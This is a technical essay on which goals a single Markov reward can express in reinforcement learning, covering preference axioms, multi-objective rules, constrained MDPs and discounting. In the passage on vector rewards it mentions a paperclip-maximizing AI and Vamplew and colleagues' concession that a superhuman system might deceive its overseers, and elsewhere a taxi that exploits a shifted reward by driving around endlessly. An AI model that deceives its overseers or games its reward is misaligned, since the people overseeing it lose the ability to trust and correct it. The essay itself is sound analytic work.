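The rewards are $r(j) = -2$ and $r(b) = -10$. The last row gives the discount, since $-11 = -2 + \gamma(j) \times (-10)$ only if $\gamma(j) = 0.9$. Two jams followed by a brake must then have a utility of $-2 + 0.9 \times (-11) = -11.9$. If the passenger's choices give this sequence a utility of −15 instead, their preferences break the fifth axiom and no Markov reward fits them.

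The passenger who forgives one hard brake but not two fails the same test. Forgiving one brake means $r(b) = 0$, and under the theorem two brakes then also have a utility of 0, for any $\gamma(b)$.

The preferences determine the discount in this theorem, so the designer can't choose it separately. If nothing after arrival matters to the passenger, $\gamma$ is 0 at arrival. The preferences also determine the rewards, except that the designer may multiply all of them by the same positive number. Doubling every reward therefore leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant to each one can change it. If a taxi gets −1 per minute until it arrives, adding 2 turns this into +1 per minute, and the best policy is then to drive around for as long as possible.

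### Memory, stakes and running totals

The fifth axiom builds on two earlier papers. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) added three axioms to the classical four and derived almost the same equation, with a discount that may depend on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed only one extra axiom, memorylessness, which requires that a person's past not affect how they rank possible futures. The forgiving passenger violates this axiom because they rank a hard brake and a smooth minute equally on a fresh ride but prefer the smooth minute after one hard brake.

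Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on $\gamma$. The limit excludes preferences in which an event makes later differences matter more. For example, if a baby falls asleep in the taxi, the parents may rank the possible rides as before but care twice as much about the differences between them, which would make $\gamma = 2$ for that event. Pitis allows such values as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

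Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also show which stronger axioms produce simpler rewards. One, which they call additivity, makes the utility an undiscounted sum of rewards. Another requires that only the starting and final states matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine. Under this second axiom, the utility is the number attached to the final state minus the number attached to the starting state.

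Even a preference about money can break the fifth axiom. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) argues that the common practice of adding up utilities from successive bets is inconsistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Suppose a gambler's utility is the square root of total winnings, so each extra dollar is worth less than the last, which is not irrational. Winning \$100 once has a utility of 10 and winning it twice has about 14.1, so a Markov reward would need $\gamma \approx 0.41$ to match both values. That would give three wins a utility of about 15.9, but the gambler's actual utility is $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17.3.

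Whether the fifth axiom holds depends on whether the transitions record everything that matters to the goal, so it should not be treated as a rule of rationality like the other four. If the gambler's observations include the winnings so far, a Markov reward can equal each increase in their square root. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives agents a similar running total, called a stock, so they can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead starts with axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, then looks for a smaller state that is sufficient.

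### When the task is a set of policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached the question from behavior. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. With trajectories she can say, for example, "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, get to the halfway point within twenty". The environment has a fixed, finite set of states, policies are deterministic, and the reward must be Markov. A reward expresses the task only if the expected returns from the starting state match Alice's specification.

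"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each of the three kinds of task, there are some combinations of task and environment where no Markov reward can express the task. For example, suppose a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

Their two main counterexamples each have only two states and two actions. In the "steady state" case, Alice accepts a single policy, but it differs from an unacceptable one only in the action it chooses in a state the agent never reaches, like the bridge that neither taxi crosses.

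The "entailment" case is more troubling because every state is reachable. Suppose a taxi passes two charging stations on each trip and should charge at exactly one of them, no matter which. The state records which station the taxi is at, but not whether it has already charged. Let $c_1$ and $d_1$ be the rewards for charging and for driving on at the first station, and $c_2$ and $d_2$ the corresponding rewards at the second.

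Charging only at the first station must beat charging at both:

$$c_1 + d_2 > c_1 + c_2, \quad \text{so} \quad d_2 > c_2$$

Charging only at the second must beat charging at neither:

$$d_1 + c_2 > d_1 + d_2, \quad \text{so} \quad c_2 > d_2$$

Both can't be true. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies $c_2$ and $d_2$ by the same factor.

Whether a single reward can express a preference also depends on whether the acceptable policies must earn the same return. Suppose the taxi should charge at least once. A reward of 1 per charge gives a return of 2 for charging at both stations, 1 for charging at only one and 0 for charging at neither, so every acceptable policy beats the only bad one. If Alice insists that the three acceptable policies earn the same return, no single reward can express the task. Charging would have to be worth the same as driving on at each station, and then never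 charging would earn the same return as the acceptable policies.

To find out whether such failures are rare, the 2021 paper drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived cases. They give little idea of how often real designers face it, because a random set of policies isn't a typical human goal.

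Linear programming, a standard way of solving for numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities, can find a suitable reward when one exists. For each policy, the method computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then the sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these frequencies. The program only has to compare acceptable policies with bad ones that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. The answer holds for the environment in question. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may not be able to rely on a single reward.

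### Which assumptions the counterexamples break

Bowling and colleagues explain the two counterexamples differently. The steady-state task breaks none of the five axioms, but it conflicts with the assumption that goals are preferences among histories, because its two policies produce the same histories. One of Pitis's axioms excludes the same case. If a designer still wants the taxi to slow down on the bridge, the most likely reason is that the taxi might cross it one day. The environment should then include a small chance of crossing, so that a reward can favor the careful policy.

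Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that a goal consisting of one deterministic policy always has a reward, namely +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This reward makes the policy optimal, but in the steady-state case a second policy is also optimal. Their claim is consistent with the counterexample because the 2021 paper requires the acceptable policy to be strictly better.

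The entailment task breaks the fifth axiom. Let $A$ be charging at the second station and $B$ driving past it. $B$ is better if the taxi charged at the first station, and $A$ is better if it drove past. Under the axiom, the first step can shrink the difference between $A$ and $B$ but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues present the argument with only one of the two possible first steps, but the contradiction requires both, since a reward could make $B$ better than $A$ if that were all the task required.

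Charging exactly once is a reasonable goal. If the state includes whether the taxi has charged, a reward of +1 for the first charge and −1 for a second expresses that goal. The counterexample therefore shows that some tasks have no Markov reward on a given set of states, but it doesn't rule out one on a better set.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence and the preference it expresses to the sentence's meaning. Different rewards can express the same preference, and some preferences may not be expressible by any reward. Their informal version of the 2021 theorem, that every finite environment has a set of policies no reward can express, overstates the result. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set. Abel and Ho also note that the five axioms are only one way to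 connect rewards with preferences, and that the alternatives remain largely unexplored.

### Do people's mistakes count against the axioms?

Psychologists have collected much evidence that people violate these axioms. Pitis cites a review of research on human choices over time, which concluded that the standard model of discounted utility "has little empirical support". He replies that his axioms describe how a rational agent should choose, and that people with limited time and brainpower will inevitably fall short. Bowling and colleagues' distinction between a goal and its pursuit supports a similar reply.

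This answer works when people would correct themselves. If someone sees how the two Allais gambles are related and changes one of their choices, the original choice was a mistake, and a reward can express the preference they end up with. The answer doesn't work for a person who understands the independence axiom and still wants the certain million, or for a designer who, on reflection, refuses to accept any risk of a crash to save minutes. In those cases the goal itself breaks an axiom. Bowling and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since their result assumes that people can express their goals rationally.

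In recorded choices, a mistake and a deliberate refusal can look the same. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that rewards inferred from people's preferences may be inadequate unless those preferences meet the axioms. An algorithm that assumes a reward exists will still return one for the designer who refuses to trade crashes off against other goals, and that reward will give a crash a finite penalty.

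## When several objectives can be replaced by a weighted sum

The axioms of rational choice apply to a preference that someone already has, but designers often start with several components and no settled way of trading them off. Suppose an operator runs one taxi in the evenings that serves two districts, north and south, on opposite sides of a river. One component gives a reward of 1 for each passenger the taxi picks up in the north, and the other does the same for the south. Waiting in the north all evening gives returns of (10, 0), and waiting in the south gives (0, 10). Driving back and forth gives only (4, 4), because crossing the river takes up much of the evening.

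The operator still needs a rule for ranking these pairs, such as taking a weighted sum or looking only at the worse-served district. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the components separate as a list (a vector), has produced many other rules. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single Markov reward can replace only the rules that amount to a weighted sum.

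### Why mixing policies forces a weighted sum

Let $J_1, \dots, J_k$ be a policy's expected returns on the $k$ components, all with the same discount factor. A multi-objective rule uses these numbers to rank all policies, including policies that choose at random. A single reward can replace the rule if it ranks every pair of policies the same way in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward can do this, then so can

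$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

for some weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$.

To see why, suppose a single reward gives the taxi an expected return of 6 for waiting in the north, 2 for waiting in the south and 0 for staying in the garage. A policy that waits north on 40% of evenings, waits south on 40% and stays in the garage on 20% has average pick-ups of (4, 4), the same as driving back and forth. Its expected return is 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. If only the pick-ups matter, driving back and forth must also have an expected return of 3.2. The same argument applies to every other pair of average pick-ups, so the expected return is always a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 for the north and 0.2 for the south.

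A policy that draws a plan at the start of the evening has to remember the draw, whereas Skalse and Abate's policies depend only on the current state. This doesn't affect expected returns, because any policy has a memoryless substitute that earns the same ones. Szepesvári (2020) explains how to build it in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. In each state, the substitute picks each action as often as the original policy picks it there, counting later visits less. It then takes every action in every state with the same discounted frequency as the original, so its expected return is the same on any Markov reward.

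The argument requires that policies with equal returns on every component tie. Skalse and Abate use this premise in their proof but don't state it in their definition of a rule. Suppose the operator also dislikes sending the taxi over the old bridge, for reasons that neither component measures. A reward that subtracts 1 for each crossing is a Markov reward, but no weights on pick-ups can reproduce it.

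For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out the smooth minimum in the fusion controllers. Suppose one policy alternates between steps that score (10, 0) and steps that score (0, 10), while another scores (5, 5) at every step. Ignoring discounting, both policies average (5, 5). But if the reward at each step is the lower of the two scores, the alternating policy gets 0 every time and the steady one gets 5. This minimum is a single Markov reward, but it isn't a weighted sum of the scores. It depends on how the scores combine at each step, which the components' total returns don't capture.

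### Harsanyi's theorem, premise by premise

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about how a society should combine its members' preferences. He assumed that the preferences of each member and of society satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

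| | Harsanyi | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| The parts | Each person's preferences have a utility function | Each component is a Markov reward |
| The whole | The group's preferences have a utility function | Some single Markov reward gives the rule's ranking |
| The link | The group is indifferent whenever every person is | Policies tie whenever all their component returns are equal |
| The lotteries | Every lottery over a finite set of outcomes | Only lotteries that some policy can produce, over a possibly infinite set of trajectories |

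Skalse and Abate needed a new proof for the last row. A taxi can't bring about every lottery, since it can't guarantee ten pick-ups in each district on the same evening. With fewer lotteries and infinitely many trajectories, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't hold in general. Their proof therefore uses the discounted frequencies with which policies take each action in each state. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in every direction the environment allows, which is enough to make the scoring formula linear.

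Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that Harsanyi's weights are the same in every state and for every policy. The operator therefore can't count northern passengers double on rainy nights by changing a weight, but a component that gives double reward for them on those nights would work.

The weights can also be negative. Pitis accepts this because some people's preference for an option may deserve to count against it. For example, if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, society might reasonably prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. The weights become positive under the stronger premise that society must prefer whatever all its members prefer. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. This is automatically true of components computed in one environment,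 but may not be true of components that represent different people's wishes.

### Ranking every policy, not only the best

The theorem would be false if the reward only had to make the desired policy optimal. A designer can make any deterministic, memoryless policy optimal by rewarding exactly the actions it prescribes. For example, an operator who wants the taxi to drive back and forth can reward it for doing so.

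Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. A reward given only for the prescribed actions ranks imperfect policies badly. For example, a taxi that waits in the north serves ten passengers and one that stays in the garage serves none, but if neither ever takes a prescribed action, both get the lowest possible total reward.

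The theorem also depends on including randomized policies. If the operator ranks the three plans by their worse-served district, driving back and forth scores 4 and the two waiting plans score 0. A reward of 1 for driving back and forth and 0 for waiting gives the same ranking. But tossing a coin each evening between waiting north and waiting south has average pick-ups of (5, 5), so the operator ranks it above driving back and forth, while the reward gives it 0 and ranks it below.

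No reward function can make a randomized policy the only optimal policy. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is optimal only if all three moves are equally good, in which case always playing rock is also optimal.

### Four rules that weights can't express

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules based on expected returns. They find that a single reward can replace each rule only in special cases where the rule is nearly trivial.

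| Rule | Which policy is better | When a single reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic priority | The one with the higher return on the top component; lower components only break ties | Every component that distinguishes policies at all gives the same ranking or its exact reverse |
| Best worst case | The one whose lowest component return is higher | One component is the lowest for every policy |
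| Thresholds met | The one that reaches more of the components' thresholds | No component has policies on both sides of its threshold |
| Constrained objective | The one with the higher main return, if both reach a minimum on another component; otherwise, the one with the higher return on that component | Both components rank policies identically, every policy reaches the minimum, or none does |

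No weighted sum of the two objectives can reproduce the worst-case rule. Under that rule, waiting north and waiting south both score 0, so a weighted sum must give the objectives equal weights to preserve the tie. With equal weights, tossing a coin to choose between north and south ties with them too, but under the worst-case rule it scores 5.

Thresholds fail the same way. If the operator wants an average of at least 6 pick-ups in each district, each waiting plan reaches one threshold and the coin toss reaches neither. The weights must again be equal, so the weighted sum is the same for all three, even though the rule ranks either waiting plan above the coin toss. Even with one component, raising the average from 3 to 5 makes no difference under this rule, but raising it from 5 to 6 does. A weighted sum can't stay constant over the first increase and then rise over the second. (The printed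 definition of this rule has the comparison backwards, but the proof uses the intended one.) The train passenger's deadline was different because it applied to each ride, so the reward could include a penalty for each late arrival.

Suppose lexicographic priority ranks policies first by hospital patients and then by ordinary fares. Waiting at the hospital for an evening gives (1, 0), working the station gives (0, 10) and staying in the garage gives (0, 0). A policy that waits at the hospital one evening in 200 and otherwise stays in the garage averages (0.005, 0). Lexicographic priority ranks this policy above working the station every evening, because 0.005 patients is more than none. But with a weight of 1,000 on patients and 1 on fares, the policy scores 5 and the station scores 10. Raising the weight on patients to 10,000 corrects this ranking, but a taxi that waits at the hospital only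 one evening in 2,000 would still score 5, below the station.

Without the garage option, any weight above 10 on patients would be enough. The taxi could then gain patients only by giving up fares, always at the same rate, so the two components would rank all policies in opposite orders. This is one of the special cases in the table.

Skalse and Abate conclude that a single Markov reward function can't express most multi-objective rules. "Most" refers to all the rules someone could write down, so the result doesn't show how many of them designers need. The 2024 paper *Multi-Objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* draws on the same mathematics in noting that a weighted sum gains nothing over a single reward function. This assumes the weights stay fixed. The paper also considers maximizing the lowest reward or the lowest few.

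### Balanced on average or balanced every evening

Driving back and forth is a problem for weighted sums even without these rules. With nonnegative weights, it scores $4(w_1 + w_2)$. The better of the two waiting plans scores at least $5(w_1 + w_2)$, because the larger of $10w_1$ and $10w_2$ can't be below their average. Driving back and forth therefore never beats both waiting plans, and it ties with the better one only if both weights are zero. Weights of −1 each rank it above both waiting plans, since −8 is more than −10, but they also rank staying in the garage above every other plan.

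A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. The returns of all such policies form the Pareto front. All three fixed plans are Pareto-optimal, but (4, 4) lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such dents as a limitation of weighted sums, because no weights can give a policy in a dent the highest sum.

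The coin toss gives (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) in both districts, so driving back and forth is no longer Pareto-optimal once policies can randomize. The front of average returns then has no dents, and every point on it has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, though other points may tie with it. At equal weights, (5, 5) ties with both waiting plans, so the coin toss is only one of the optimal choices.

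However, the coin toss never produces a balanced evening. Every evening, one district gets ten pick-ups and the other gets none. Whether this is acceptable depends on when the operator applies the worst-case rule:

| | Waiting north or south by coin toss | Driving back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two average returns | 5 | 4 |
| Average of each evening's lower return | 0 | 4 |

The top row gives the utility of the average returns, known as scalarized expected returns, and the bottom row gives the average utility of the returns, known as expected scalarized returns. The first measure suits an operator who cares about service over a whole year, but someone stranded in the south tonight would presumably prefer the second.

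A rule that applies to each evening separately poses less of a problem for the reward hypothesis. It meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because it assigns each history a utility, here the lower of the evening's two totals, and averages those utilities. The reward for a pick-up is the resulting increase in the lower total. With 3 pick-ups in the north and 5 in the south, picking up another passenger earns a reward of 1 in the north and 0 in the south. This reward is Markov if the state includes both totals, but the agent must then keep tracking them after training ends. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* is a 2026 paper about this requirement.

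Skalse and Abate's informal explanation of the worst-case result fits the evening-by-evening version better than the one they prove. They imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses between a point on one component and a point on another, and they suggest that the best choice may depend on which it has collected more of. That is true if each episode must be balanced, but for average returns, an agent that tosses a coin at every step does just as well without remembering what it has collected.

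### A minimum on one objective

Designers often set a limit on one component and maximize another, which is called a constrained Markov decision process. Szepesvári gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

Suppose the taxi operator has solar panels and wants to earn as much as possible without using more electricity, on average, than the panels supply. The first reward component is earnings and the second is surplus electricity, whose expected return must be at least 0. A busy shift, $X$, gives (10, −1), an evening spent charging, $Y$, gives (0, 1), and a short shift, $Z$, gives (1, 0).

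$Z$ is better than $X$, because $X$ breaks the limit. Now mix each of them equally with $Y$:

$$\tfrac12 X + \tfrac12 Y = (5, 0), \qquad \tfrac12 Z + \tfrac12 Y = (0.5, 0.5)$$

Both mixtures stay within the limit, and the one with $X$ yields ten times as much. Mixing the same alternative into both options has therefore reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

The same three evenings violate continuity. $Z$ is better than $Y$, which is better than $X$, so continuity requires some mixture $pZ + (1-p)X$ to be exactly as good as $Y$. The mixture's expected surplus is $-(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ below 1, so each of these mixtures is worse than $Y$. At $p = 1$ the mixture is $Z$, which is better than $Y$, so no mixture is exactly as good as $Y$.

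Bowling and colleagues use a small environment to show both failures, but their example for continuity contains mistakes. They mix the middle option with the worst one, whereas the axiom mixes the best with the worst. They also count a history as breaking the limit when it doesn't, according to their table of returns. Their conclusion is still correct because other histories in the table do violate continuity.

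Even a very large penalty for breaking the limit would not solve the problem. If earnings have a weight of 1 and surplus has a weight of $\lambda$, $X$ scores $10 - \lambda$ and $Y$ scores $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 5, the agent always works the busy shift and breaks the limit. At any weight above 5, it charges every evening and earns nothing. At exactly 5, $X$, $Y$ and every mixture of them tie, so the agent has no reason to choose the even mixture that the operator wants. Szepesvári makes the general point that the best weights, which make the right policy optimal, can also make wrong policies optimal.

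In his own example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right for 1 on the main component and −1 on the constrained one. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. Only the next reward counts, and the constrained return must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, the best policy moves right from there a third of the time and earns an average of 0.5 on the main component. The best deterministic policy that respects the limit never moves, and earns 0.25. If the agent starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best policy moves right from there two-thirds of the time. With a single reward, some deterministic policy is best from every starting point.

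Szepesvári acknowledges that randomizing is hard to justify in some applications, such as self-driving cars, where people want to know why the car did what it did. But requiring deterministic policies makes the computation much harder. Even determining whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is at least as hard as finding a route that visits every junction in a road network exactly once, and no known method does that quickly on all large networks.

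Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, extend the negative result to a wider class of goals, the convex functions of how often a policy takes each action in each state. This class includes constrained problems and learning to imitate an expert. The paper shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action and doesn't change over time cannot, in general, express such goals.

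Changing the weights during training can work when fixed weights fail. Szepesvári proposes raising $\lambda$ whenever the current policy breaks the limit, lowering it otherwise, and adjusting it faster than the policy. In his small simulation, the policy settled at the right mixture, though slowly and with oscillations. When $\lambda$ adjusted more slowly than the policy, as in most of the papers he had read, the policy kept swinging between extremes. He had not seen a full analysis of his version.

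Skalse and Abate suggest a related approach for any rule with a smooth formula. The learner computes how much a small rise in each component's return would improve the rule's score, and uses those amounts as temporary weights. If the operator wants to maximize the product of the two districts' average pick-ups, and the current averages are 8 in the north and 2 in the south, the temporary weights are 2 for the north and 8 for the south.

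Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints. He still recommends that researchers focus on single rewards, because methods for optimizing one reward can be used as parts of methods for constrained problems.

### Is the constraint itself irrational?

Bowling and colleagues answer that a constrained objective isn't always a goal in their sense, since it can violate the axioms. A person who wants a limit might reject the independence axiom, so an argument from independence alone would be unconvincing. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues identify a weaker principle, sequential consistency, which they find much harder to reject. Under this principle, what is best after a given history shouldn't depend on other histories that could have happened but didn't.

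The solar-powered taxi violates this principle. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a concert tonight. If there is a concert, the taxi can work the busy shift or the short one. Otherwise, it will charge. Before the operator knows, the best plan is to work the busy shift if the concert takes place, because the expected returns of that plan are (5, 0). Once the concert is certain, the busy shift has an expected surplus of −1, so an operator who applies the same limit from that moment switches to the short shift. The only change is that an evening of charging, which would have offset the extra electricity, is no longer possible.

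The objection is strong if there is only one evening, but much weaker if the operator runs the taxi all year and the limit applies to the year's electricity. The evenings of charging then really happen, so it makes sense for their surplus to offset the electricity used on busy shifts. But the year's surplus is now part of the history, so the operator could write a reward that depends on the running surplus and heavily penalizes ending the year below 0. This approach doesn't work for a limit on an expected value, such as an average over many possible years. A defender of the reward hypothesis would have to argue that few people have such goals once they think them through.

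### Vector rewards against scalar rewards

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations are too restrictive because they miss policies in concave regions of a Pareto front and can't express lexicographic priority. They want agents to receive a vector of rewards and maximize a utility function that captures the desired trade-off.

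That utility is usually a single number too, which gives defenders of scalar reward their best reply. If the utility applies to the returns of each episode, a scalar reward can express it once the state includes the running totals. If it applies to average returns and isn't a weighted sum, no Markov reward can express it, but then the goal violates the independence axiom. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that constraints on several rewards can separate good policies from bad ones where no single Markov reward can. Bowling and colleagues accept the result but respond that the extra expressive power requires giving up at least one axiom. Whether this counts against vector rewards or against the axioms depends on how reasonable the goal is.

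The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues consider multi-objective learning a special case, and expect a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues consider scalar reward the special case, because a scalar is a vector of length one. That is correct as notation, and by the theorem, vector rewards can express more goals. But a vector reward doesn't define a task until someone adds a rule for ranking the vectors, and Skalse and Abate observe that most existing algorithms handle only one particular rule.

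Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, company and sex. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours or days. Dopamine, a candidate for a single reward signal, seems to reflect the difference between actual and expected reward, not the reward itself. One brain region may value different things in a common currency, but their relative values change. For example, food is worth more to a hungry animal.

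This evidence counts against fixed weights more than against scalar reward. A reward may depend on the state, and if the state includes how hungry the animal is, the same meal can earn more reward when the animal is hungrier. A penalty for every second of pain discourages delay without a separate system. The biology does suggest that using several signals is a practical way to build an intelligent creature. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution did, but they think it makes more sense for designers to build them in directly.

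Their most practical argument is that an agent that sees only the total reward has no basis for adapting when the designer revises the weights, whereas one that learns about each component can switch almost immediately. *LEMUR* (2026) applies this idea to human feedback. It warns that a single reward learned from people's comparisons can conflate distinct criteria, so it learns a separate reward model from each stream of feedback, then trains a set of policies with different trade-offs. A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept all of this, because the hypothesis is about what one number can express and doesn't rule out storing the components separately.

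Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector in *Reward is enough* to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They propose that an agent learn policies for many trade-offs and that human overseers choose among them, revising the choice after seeing the results. If a parrot flies into an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh animal safety against production, the system should ask a human or shut down safely if it can. Separate components would help the overseers see which trade-off the system had made, but only if someone had written a component for animals. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers.

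Skalse and Abate later gave Vamplew and colleagues' claim about expressive power a mathematical basis, but they left open how much an agent loses when a designer approximates a multi-objective rule with a single reward. The loss is sometimes small. If hospital patients have a weight of 1,000 and two policies differ by at most ten fares an evening, the weighted sum can misrank them only if they differ by less than one patient every 100 evenings.

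## Goals that depend on timing, risk or what remains possible

The weighted-sum theorem assumes that all components share one discount factor, but people's discount rates differ. A household robot might serve Alice, who is patient, and Bob, who isn't. A single person can also be patient about some things and impatient about others.

### Work, play and two discount factors

In Pitis's example, a person chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5 on one component, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the person cares mostly about playing today. A day of work earns 0.3 on the other, which has a discount factor of 0.9 because the benefits of work come later and it matters little whether the work happens today or tomorrow. The value of a plan is the sum of its two discounted returns.

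| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow, however, the same four plans have the same values, so the person plays again and postpones work another day. Someone who replans every morning plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

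No Markov reward can rank playing once and then working above both playing forever and working forever, because the state is the same every day. Play and work therefore each earn a fixed reward, and with one discount factor, the value of playing once and then working always lies between the values of the other two plans.

### Why the discount factors have to match

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires the preferences behind each component, and the combined preferences, to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to be dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent will still prefer tomorrow the plan it prefers today for tomorrow. He also requires Pareto indifference, a condition from Harsanyi's theorem under which the combination must be indifferent whenever every component is. Finally, the method of combining must work for any component preferences, and each component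 must be able to affect the result. If the agent has at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no combined preference can meet all these requirements.

The core of the proof is to calculate one quantity in two ways. Suppose the agent takes some action today and then follows one of two plans from tomorrow. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between the plans' values tomorrow on the two components. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum, so one can discount each difference at its own rate and then add them up. Or one can add them first and discount the total at the combined rate $\gamma$. Both calculations give the difference between the plans as seen from today, so

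$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

The equation must hold for every pair of plans. If two plans differ only on the first component, $\Delta_2 = 0$ and the equation reduces to $\gamma_1 = \gamma$. If they differ only on the second, it reduces to $\gamma_2 = \gamma$. The two components must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that the method work for any component preferences.

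One solution is to impose the same discount factor on every component. Pitis leaves open whether an "objective" time preference exists that would justify this. Imposing a shared discount factor on Alice and Bob would override what at least one of them wants.

### Weights that change over time

Pitis's own remedy is to let the weights depend on the history. The state carries one extra number $y_i$ for each component, which starts at 1 and multiplies that component's weight. After each step, the agent updates it:

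$$y_i \leftarrow y_i \times \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}$$

With a combined discount factor of 0.9, the weight on work stays the same and the weight on play shrinks by a factor of 5/9 each day. Play is worth 0.5 today, 0.28 tomorrow and 0.15 the day after, while work is always worth 0.3. The agent plays once, then works, and never has a reason to change the plan.

In this example, it is enough to track how many days have passed, though Pitis describes the remedy as keeping track of past play. The extra numbers depend only on the day count, so an agent that worked on the first day wouldn't get its day of play later. The agent's past actions would matter only if the discount factors varied with them.

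The remedy also makes the agent's first-day preferences govern every later day, because the agent always sticks to its plan. Pitis thinks this is a strong case against using dynamic consistency over long periods, since people change and later generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which a parameter $\eta$ controls how slowly old weights give way to current ones.

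He tests it on a person whose taste shifts over ten days from constant play to occasional play. With $\eta = 1$, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.105. With $\eta = 0$, the agent follows each day's own taste, and the value drops to 2.635. Setting $\eta$ to 0.9 instead of 1 therefore lowers the value by about 3% but still satisfies the later taste for occasional play.

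### Caution about the total

Skalse and Abate consider a choice between a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected return takes it. Many people would prefer the sure 5. Economists usually model such caution with a concave utility function, one that rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the return, the sure 5 has a utility of $\sqrt5$, about 2.24, while the gamble's utility averages about 1.66.

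If the agent receives a single payment, the designer can use the square root of that payment as the reward. This fails when payments accumulate, as with the gambler whose utility was the square root of total winnings, because the sum of the square roots is not generally the square root of the sum. The designer then needs a second Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the first reward's return.

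Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the returns of two Markov rewards. If they rank all trajectories (infinite sequences of states and actions) in the same order, then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

This is an affine function, which only stretches and shifts the scale. It can't change which of two lotteries has the higher average, so the second reward also favors the gamble.

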